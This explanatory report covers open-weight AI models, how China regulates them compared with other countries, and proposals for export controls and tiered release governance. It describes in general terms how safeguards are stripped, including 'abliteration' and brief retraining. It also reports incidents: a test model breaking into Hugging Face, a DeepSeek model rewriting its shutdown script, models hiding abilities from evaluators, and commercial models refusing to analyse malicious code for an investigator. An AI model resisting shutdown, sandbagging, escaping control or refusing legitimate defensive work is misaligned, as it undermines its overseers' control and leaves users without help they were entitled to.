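# AI regulation in China, the United States and the United Kingdom, and the spread of risky open models

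## What is an open-weight model, and why does one country's release affect all the others?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users reach the model only through the developer's own service, typically a website or a programming interface (API). OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep their most capable models closed, while Chinese companies publish the weights of many of theirs. The strongest open-weight models now come from China. People in London and Chicago can download weights the same day a company in Beijing or Hangzhou puts them online, so people outside China have a stake in what Chinese law lets those companies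 do.

### Weights, and who publishes them

Training a language model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, until the model gives good answers. These numbers determine what the model produces from any given input. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. The download fits on an ordinary external hard drive, at 1.56 terabytes according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews 科技新報's *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Nobody can read such a file line by line as a programmer reads source code, but anyone who has it can train the model further.

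Most of these models are not strictly open source, because their developers withhold the training data and training code, although journalists often use that term for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their data and code and no conditions on use. For misuse, the most important distinction is whether people have the model file themselves or can only send requests to someone else's computer. Moonshot's licence for K3 allows most commercial use and adds conditions for large companies that sell access to the model, but a licence is unlikely to deter a criminal.

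More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish powerful models, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found. These five matter most here:

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model of January 2025 shocked investors so badly that the American chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history.
- Alibaba, the technology and cloud computing giant, publishes the Qwen models in many sizes.
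- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, including K3.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models; GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government body that tests AI models).
- MiniMax is another of the fast-growing start-ups, in the same group of "tiger" companies as Moonshot and Z.ai.

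### What a developer gives up by publishing

Developers build some safeguards against misuse into the model itself. For instance, they may train it to refuse requests for ransomware, or exclude from its training data virology papers that might help somebody grow a pathogen. They run other safeguards on their own servers, where they filter what users type and what the model answers, monitor for signs of abuse, and ban accounts. When developers publish a model's weights, other people can run it without the safeguards on those servers.

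The loss is easiest to see by going through what the developer of a closed model can do on the day after release.

When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its computers, so its staff can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account. A person who runs a downloaded model on a private machine sends nothing back to the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that once the weights are out, developers cannot observe misuse or attribute it to anyone. This admission is notable because the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai.

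The developer of an open-weight model may publish a filter along with the weights, and a business building a product on the model may find it useful. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external tools as trivial for users to disable.

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break its rules. People who download an open-weight model can run it without an account, so its developer has no way to cut them off.

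When researchers discover a new way round a closed model's refusals, the developer can fix the model for every user at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old file.

The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not withdraw and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

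Publishing the weights removes all five controls. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the model, and most of them are fragile. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests AI models. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that minutes of further training on a few dozen examples can undo even the methods designed to resist tampering. Safeguards can also be removed without further training. In 2024 the researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing that part made the model much more willing to answer. Hobbyists call this "abliteration". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted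 more than 6,500 models with tags advertising that their safeguards had been removed.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more robust defence, because users cannot extract knowledge that the model never acquired. AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found this more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards. But a user can still give the model the missing documents while it runs, and it is unclear how a developer could filter out knowledge of how to attack computers without also losing the knowledge needed to defend them.

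Closed models can be misused too. People still get round their safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* opens with a case in which people used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. But the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice the misuse and respond.

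### Why nobody can recall a published model

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can do much more to control a model before publishing its weights than afterwards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could use it in controlled settings while Z.ai tested it and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights. By early October Hugging Face had taken down a copy whose maker advertised it as altered for offensive cyber work. In November Stokel-Walker found other GLM-5.3 copies still on the site with their safeguards removed, including one from the same maker.

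According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from a hosting site is a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions, who may not know where else to look. Removal does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The decision to publish is therefore the last chance the developer or its government has to fully control who can use the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda for AI safety, warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released as open weights, even if their developers include safeguards.

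National borders hardly slow the spread of an open model. Moonshot put K3 online at 11 p.m. Beijing time. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud announced support for it in China the same day, as did three computing providers abroad, Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, according to *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026) by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. From then on, a customer could use a Chinese model without dealing with any Chinese company. If a Chinese regulator had changed its mind the next morning, it could have given orders to Moonshot but not to the foreign providers.

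It is also hard to know where the copies go. Hugging Face counts downloads, and Chinese models accounted for 41% of them in August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. But a downloaded model may end up in a university laboratory or a hospital, or may never be run. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source has complete information.

### What still limits use

Someone who has the model file may still lack the hardware to run it. On its Kimi website, Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI models. The technology columnist 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, priced that hardware at about 17 million yuan, well over two million US dollars, and put its power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can deliver. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks at each step,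 but this saves less hardware than one might expect, because the operator has to keep all 896 in fast memory in case any of them is needed next.

For most people, renting a model is cheaper than running it themselves. Moonshot charges 15 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) that K3 produces, and other companies host open-weight models too. Renting brings back a middleman who can see the traffic and add filters, but the customer can choose one who does little checking. Smaller models are also easier to run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of K3's count. Running costs can be very low. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack on a computer network cost roughly 85 dollars with Anthropic's closed Opus models, an estimated 46 dollars with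 GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Skill is the remaining limit, and probably the weakest. Many users have neither the ability nor the motive to strip a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger from the very largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford both the machines and the engineers. But they also explain in the same framework that this is only partly reassuring, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. Ordinary users would then not need to know how the safeguards were removed, though they would still need 64 accelerators to run the model.

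### The risks at issue, and the benefits

Four kinds of harm come up repeatedly in the debate about Chinese models.

- Cyberattacks: when GLM-5.2 came out, security researchers worried that advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper and easier to obtain, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported.
- Biological and chemical weapons: the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now beat its baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and that they can increasingly help with laboratory work as it happens.
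- Abusive imagery: altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues.
- Systems acting outside their operators' control: in July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face on its own, as CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* recounts.

The last of these is the least connected with openness. OpenAI is mainly a closed developer, and it was supervising the model, which was experimental. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. One of the two organisations behind that judgement sells AI models and publishes their weights, so the judgement deserves some caution, but the Hugging Face case gives no reason to reject it.

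AISI spends much of its time measuring these dangers, but it also describes several benefits of open-weight models. An organisation can host a model privately, without sending data back to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and pay only for the computing. No provider can alter or discontinue the organisation's copy, so the organisation can rely on it. Openness also lets many more people probe a model for faults, makes the market less concentrated, and allows certain kinds of safety research that need the weights themselves, including some of AISI's own.

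For example, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

### The claim under examination

The common worry that lax Chinese rules are spreading dangerous AI consists of four linked claims.

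1. Chinese rules permit releases that the rules of other countries would stop.
2. The released models are capable, and their safeguards are poor.
3. People with bad aims use them.
4. The harm exceeds what would have happened anyway.

Each of these can be false while the other three are true, and the conclusion depends on which one is false. If American and British law would also have allowed the model's release, the model may still be as dangerous as its critics fear, but the difference in regulation is not the cause, and bringing Chinese law into line with American or British law would not help. If the rules do differ but the models are too weak to add much to an attacker's abilities, the difference has done little damage so far. Fewer criminals than expected might also use capable, unguarded models, because closed models or older tools work well enough for them.

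The claim about extra harm is the hardest to settle, because it compares the world with one that nobody can observe. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The researcher Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue that the risk of an open model has to be measured against its substitutes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) takes up this argument and recasts part of the question as how long each would-be attacker must wait for an equally good model if a developer holds one back. An attacker who can switch to another model next week is hardly delayed. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point to Hall about American policy. Once capable models are freely available, he said, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

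Measured this way, each new release seems to add little risk compared with the one before it, and a developer can point to a rival's recent model as justification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, however, that these small increases can add up to a large one, even if each release seemed acceptable at the time.

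## What does Chinese law require of AI developers, and does it cover publishing weights?

Chinese law places many requirements on companies that offer AI services to the public in China, but very few on companies that only publish weights. To run a chatbot in China, a developer has to test it, file it with a regulator, label what it generates and monitor what users type. But none of the main AI rules requires the developer to check whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon before uploading it to a foreign website.

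China has no single AI law. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists thirteen laws, regulations and standards that apply instead, from the Personal Information Protection Law to a technical standard for labels. The 2023 rules on generative AI services are the most important for open-weight models, because they determine which developers must go through the regulator.

### Whom the 2023 rules cover

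The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) with six other government bodies in July 2023. The Measures took effect on 15 August. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to that public.

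Regulators deliberately added an explicit exemption for research and internal use after the consultation. The draft that the CAC released for comment in April 2023 did not include one. As 段, 蔡 and 金 explain in *平衡与发展* (2023), the change greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model.

Article 2 does not mention model weights. A company that uploads weights to a site abroad is not generating content for anybody, so on the most natural reading it is not providing a service and the Measures do not apply to the upload. The national standard for testing these services supports this reading because it defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." The "etc." leaves a little room for argument, as does Duan's warning that regulators may treat a foreign AI system as aimed at the Chinese market if people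 in China can easily use it, without blocked addresses or phone checks to stop them. But Duan's warning is about services that run abroad, and applying it to files would be a stretch.

Article 4 of the Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*) bars the services they cover from producing content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, or encourages separatism. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false information. Providers must also take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data and improve the model. The duties therefore extend to training, but only for a model that ends up in a public service.

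### Filing, and what happens to those who skip it

As 解 and 赵 explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), Article 17 sets requirements beyond the content rules for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include most general chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment, file their algorithms with the CAC, and update the filing when the algorithm changes. Large language models also go through a launch filing, in which officials examine the safety of the service before the public can use it.

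App stores help to enforce these rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The operator cited earlier rules on synthetic media and told the developers they lacked the licences needed in China. The CAC and other authorities later ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. According to Duan, it targeted services offered to the public without filing or registration, people selling tools and tutorials for unauthorised AI products, companies that managed their training data badly, and AI-generated rumours.

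The penalties in the Measures are mild. The April draft included fines and allowed regulators to end a provider's use of generative AI. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final Article 21 dropped both. If no other law sets a penalty, the regulator first tells the provider to fix the breach, and it can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. Heavier penalties come from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct is a crime.

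Suspension is a threat to a company whose income depends on a chatbot, but it would not remove the copies of a model file that thousands of people have already made.

### What a service has to pass

The most detailed requirements are in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 and is translated into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials refer to standards of this kind when they assess a launch filing, so a provider that ignored it would be taking a considerable risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax were among the organisations that helped to draft it.

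Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting material from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, the provider samples it and may not use it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images and so on), and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

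To test the model's answers, the provider then compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and refreshes it every month. People review the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software reviews another sample of at least 1,000. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A further test measures refusals, using at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, so a general-purpose model cannot pass by declining to talk about politics.

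The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information;
- nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health;
- five are commercial, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets;
- seven concern other people's rights, including privacy, reputation, and physical and mental health;
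- two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

None of the 31 names biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The list would probably still cover some dangerous requests. An examiner could treat bomb-making instructions as promoting terrorism, or put them under the catch-all entry for content that other laws prohibit. But the model would pass by refusing, so the test would not show whether it could give working instructions, or how well it could explain them, once someone had removed its refusals.

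The 90% pass mark also makes more sense for political speech than for weapons. A chatbot that gives 100 objectionable answers to 1,000 provocative questions may be tolerable if the worst are insulting, but not if even a few contain working instructions for making a nerve agent.

The standard does have one useful effect on published weights. Its 90% rule applies to what the model produces before any filtering, so a provider has to train at least some of the required behaviour into the weights. If the provider later publishes those weights, they keep that training. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) likewise notes that Chinese models are released with a degree of political discipline built in. Users abroad therefore get some of the effects of Chinese regulation, including the censorship, until somebody retrains the model.

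A newer official project has much the same priorities. In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will also cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard. Testers will use jailbreaks to try to get round the models' safeguards, which is relevant to misuse, but none of the six dimensions measures dangerous capability.

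It is hard to tell how strictly officials apply the existing tests. In a note on the translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the editor doubts that the more stringent requirements are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how fast they release new models. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data, find backdoors (hidden ways in) in open-source components, and measure the strength of safeguards.

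### Labels and the Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Duan describes a visible label that tells people they are looking at AI output and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The accompanying technical standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. Like the Interim Measures, the labelling rules rely on other laws for penalties. A company running a service can automatically label everything that leaves its servers, but someone running downloaded weights abroad has no duty under these rules to label anything and can leave out the labelling software.

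As a statute, the Cybersecurity Law outranks all of these measures. The national legislature's Standing Committee amended it in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*, the amendments were meant to support AI and expand enforcement. They brought AI into one of China's main technology laws, but the newsletter AI Safety in China found that they created no new binding duties for AI developers. The amendments did not require companies to get the regulator's approval before publishing weights.

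Companies that run networks and handle data still have older duties. Just Security's *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation* explains, for instance, that under a regulation in force since January 2025, companies that provide generative AI services must prepare for data breaches and report any breach within 24 hours. This helps protect people whose conversations a company stores, but it has little bearing on what other people do with the company's model.

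### One model by two routes

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has just trained a capable model. It wants to offer a chatbot to people in China and to publish the weights on a site abroad.

For the chatbot, the company samples its training data, runs the question banks, carries out the security assessment and submits its filing. Once the service opens, the company has to scan what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and handle complaints. It also labels the output and reassesses safety if it makes an important change to the model.

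For the weights, it uploads a file.

| Duty | Chatbot for the public in mainland China | The same weights on a foreign site |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing | Yes, if the service can shape opinion or mobilise people | No |
| Tests for the 31 content risks | Yes, in practice, as part of filing | Only if the company also runs a Chinese service on the model |
| Monitoring of users | Yes | No, and the developer could not do it |
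| Labels on output | Yes | Not for the uploader; anyone offering a public service in China must add them |
| Tests for help with weapons or hacking, or for loss of control | No | No |
| Main sanction | Order to correct, then suspension | No specific one; general law applies |

After the upload, China's general statutes on personal data, data security and copyright still apply to what the company did in China, including training the model. A company like this usually runs a Chinese chatbot as well, so the regulator will see some version of the model. But the filing covers the chatbot service. The Measures require neither a successful filing before the upload nor a separate filing for the weights.

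A model can behave differently when people download its weights than when they use it through the provider's service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 12% of the time with the provider's filters running and 40% of the time without them. People who download the weights would get the model without those filters.

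On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate internal approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Previously, approval to host a model implied approval to publish its weights. The Interim Measures do not make this distinction, and DeepSeek can change its own policy.

Chinese regulators have addressed models that leave a provider's servers, at least when the provider still has a customer using them. The standard has a section on models that run on phones and other devices. The user has to activate the service through an official channel, the device has to check output against a keyword list and keep safety logs, and the provider has to send security updates whenever the device goes online. This gives the provider some control over a model it no longer hosts.

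### When somebody else deploys the model

If a third company downloads the weights and builds a chatbot for the Chinese public, that company is the service provider and must meet the duties in the first column of the table. If it serves only customers in Germany, and people in China cannot readily use the service, the Measures do not apply to it.

The Hangzhou Internet Court took a similar approach in a copyright ruling in February 2025. It ruled against a platform on which users could generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The platform used an open-source image model and offered LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt a larger model to a particular subject. The court found that the platform had failed to take adequate measures against infringement. According to Just Security, the court considered it important that the platform dealt directly with users, had modified the open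 model for specific purposes, and made money from the results. The duty of care fell on the business that adapted and sold the model. The ruling is about copyright, so it is only a rough guide to how a court would treat a cyberattack, but its reasoning would tend to protect a developer that publishes a general-purpose model and takes no part in what others build with it.

In 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, set out a broader approach to liability in an official opinion. In February of that year, Duan had described an unresolved debate between those who wanted to hold AI developers liable without proof of fault, as with other defective products, and those who feared this would stifle innovation. For generative AI that runs as software, the court decided that harm alone is not enough and that a provider is liable only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety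 Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to its users. The standard is harsher for AI with a physical body, such as a robot.

This could matter for open weights, because a claimant might argue that a developer was careless to publish a highly autonomous model with weak safeguards. But the argument would currently be hard to win, because no rule requires the developer to test for dangerous abilities before publication, so the claimant could not point to a specific duty the developer had breached. The claimant would also have to show that the developer was responsible for the harm, rather than the person who removed the safeguards and launched the attack. A victim abroad might struggle even to identify which model the attacker used.

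### Official guidance on the risks of open models

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best evidence that Chinese officials know about the dangers that the binding rules leave out. TC260, a committee under the CAC that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, has revised the framework every September since 2024.

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework already included a scenario in which a future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Version 2.0, from September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists lightweight open-source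 models, which had made AI easier for newcomers to use, among the developments that prompted the revision. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the risks listed in Version 2.0 include the abuse of open-source models and the misuse of AI for weapons.

The framework, including version 2.0, is not legally binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a guide to how China's AI policy community thinks about risk, and as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps of regulation.

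TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Western critics also stress these two weaknesses. The framework criticises closed models too, because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders find those rules hard to audit. It warns that AI lets attackers carry out complex intrusions by giving instructions in ordinary language. It also cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

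This version is also voluntary, but a company might be unwise to treat it as optional. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). A court might also consider it when deciding whether a developer had been careless. Wen also notes that it calls for stronger management of open-source safety.

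In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that go further on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and envisage outside researchers testing open models. But developers can currently publish a model without commissioning an outside assessment.

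### Plans for an AI law

A general AI law could close the gap, and the government has become keener on one. In February 2026 Duan thought such a law unlikely in the near future, based on the State Council's legislative plan for 2025. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Then on 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning body, announced that China would speed up the legislation itself.

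凤凰网's *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, told journalists the government would set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of a model. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities. To ease the burden, the government would provide transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try things out under supervision. Wang also said that China would keep encouraging open AI development during the current five-year plan.

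Standards for the whole life of a model could include tests before publication, or they could equally be a longer version of the existing content tests. Wang's remarks fit either possibility and did not include a date for a bill.

Scholars have been quicker to produce drafts. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that a group at Nanjing University has proposed a short "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. It is the third such proposal from academics, and none of the three binds the government.

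Regulators keep adding rules for particular products. Rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, and in April the CAC published a draft on digital avatars, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* summarises. Both concern services to people in China. A draft on ethics reviews from August 2025 is more relevant to open weights. Duan explains that it would apply to AI research and development in mainland China that poses ethical risks in areas such as life and health or public order. It could therefore cover a laboratory that publishes weights but never runs a chatbot. However, an ethics review need not involve measuring what a model can do, and as of February 2026 the draft had been through consultation but was not final.

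### Whether "weaker" is the right word

China regulates public AI services more strictly than the United States does. American companies do not have to submit a chatbot to a federal regulator and show that 90% of its answers avoid a list of political and social offences. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many Chinese experts are irritated by the claim that China's rules are weaker, because they think China has already built a fairly comprehensive system while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework.

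The experts have a point, but most of the system they describe protects people in China, and the Chinese state, from what a chatbot might say. A test for separatist content does not protect a hospital abroad from someone who uses a Chinese model to attack its network. The Interim Measures leave developers almost entirely free to publish weights. Whether Chinese law is looser than American law on this point depends on whether American law restricts publication more, not on how strict China's chatbot rules are.

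The Chinese government still has control over the release of weights, even without a rule. Webster argues that Beijing certainly has the power to stop companies from releasing them, by legal or other means, and must therefore have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. The releases show only that officials did not step in, which could also be due to inattention or disagreement among agencies. But these were some of the most closely watched technology launches in the country, so Webster is probably right that officials knowingly allowed them. They may not always do so. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that China may introduce "tiered governance", which would control stronger models more closely, and the government can also restrict technology exports.

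## Is China moving to restrict the release of its strongest models?

China has started to restrict releases, but its plans would still let nearly every open release go ahead. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on the country's largest and best-performing AI models and ordered companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to publish a listed model's weights for the first time, though the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) intends to issue these licences almost automatically. Officials would know about a release in advance, but the ministry's account of the plans includes no commitment to test the model first.

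### Xi Jinping's speech

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote on 17 July that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. The same day, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded from this that China would keep publishing its best models whatever the risks.

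Webster thinks they overlooked half of the speech. The first of Xi's four views on AI development was about openness and shared benefit, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Mandarin generally uses one word for both security and safety, so the second view could cover a stolen model as well as a model that ignores its operators. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has pointed out that "control" here also means more than stopping an AI system from going rogue.

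Neither half of Xi's message was new. In 2014 he called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving both equal emphasis. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to China's 2017 plan for AI, written before the era of large language models, where it referred to sharing technology in general. The phrase now also covers open weights, but Xi was repeating an established slogan, so his speech is weak evidence of any decision about them.

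Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to strike the balance. He doubts that political dissent would push it towards control, because anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China has to get through identity checks and surveillance, with or without an AI model, and the most capable models need very expensive hardware. He finds it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would, although they evidently had not done so by then.

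A senior engineer at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, gave the Jamestown Foundation's analysts a related explanation for the lack of alarm. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has the computing power, already has stronger models of its own. This argument is reasonable for threats from other states but less convincing for criminals, who can do damage without threatening a whole country, and it weakens as smaller models improve. The engineer also works for a company that gains from publishing its models.

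### Tiered governance

Chinese legal scholars have spent several years looking for a compromise between publishing every model and publishing none. They usually propose tiered governance (分级管理), under which developers could publish ordinary models freely, the authorities would review stronger ones, and the most sensitive would stay unpublished.

Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, set out the clearest version in May 2026, at a roundtable that the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court had convened. Chen proposed three tiers:

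1. For basic and general-purpose open-source technology, the developer would file with a regulator.
2. For strategic and frontier technology, the developer would face real export controls and have to undergo a security assessment.
3. For core technology that bears on national security, the developer would in principle not publish at all, or would publish only in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope.

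Huang Li, another scholar, goes further and proposes a "negative list" of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. A major project of the National Social Science Fund, a state research funder, supported this work.

The two proposals could treat the same model very differently. Chen sorts models by how strategically important the technology is, and Huang by what people could do with them. Suppose a small company trains an unremarkable model on a large collection of virology papers, and the model gives good advice on growing a pathogen. Chen's scheme might class it as general-purpose technology and require only a filing, while Huang's list would block its release.

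Huang's approach is closer to what critics abroad want, but the second item on the list is very broad. A model that is good at writing code is usually also good at finding faults in it, so a strict reading would stop Chinese companies from publishing almost any strong coding model. It would also take those models away from defenders, who look for the same faults so they can fix them. Officials would need a threshold based on something like how serious the vulnerabilities are or how much human help the model needs, and choosing one is much harder than agreeing on the principle.

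Other supporters of tiers include Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhou led the group that wrote the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, an expert draft that neither the legislature nor the State Council had requested. Gu Lingyun of Peking University, who spoke at the same roundtable as Chen, worried that nobody can recall published weights but also described open weights as digital infrastructure that matters for national sovereignty, and these two concerns show why a middle course appeals to supporters of tiers. A ministry or bank that holds the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can switch it off.

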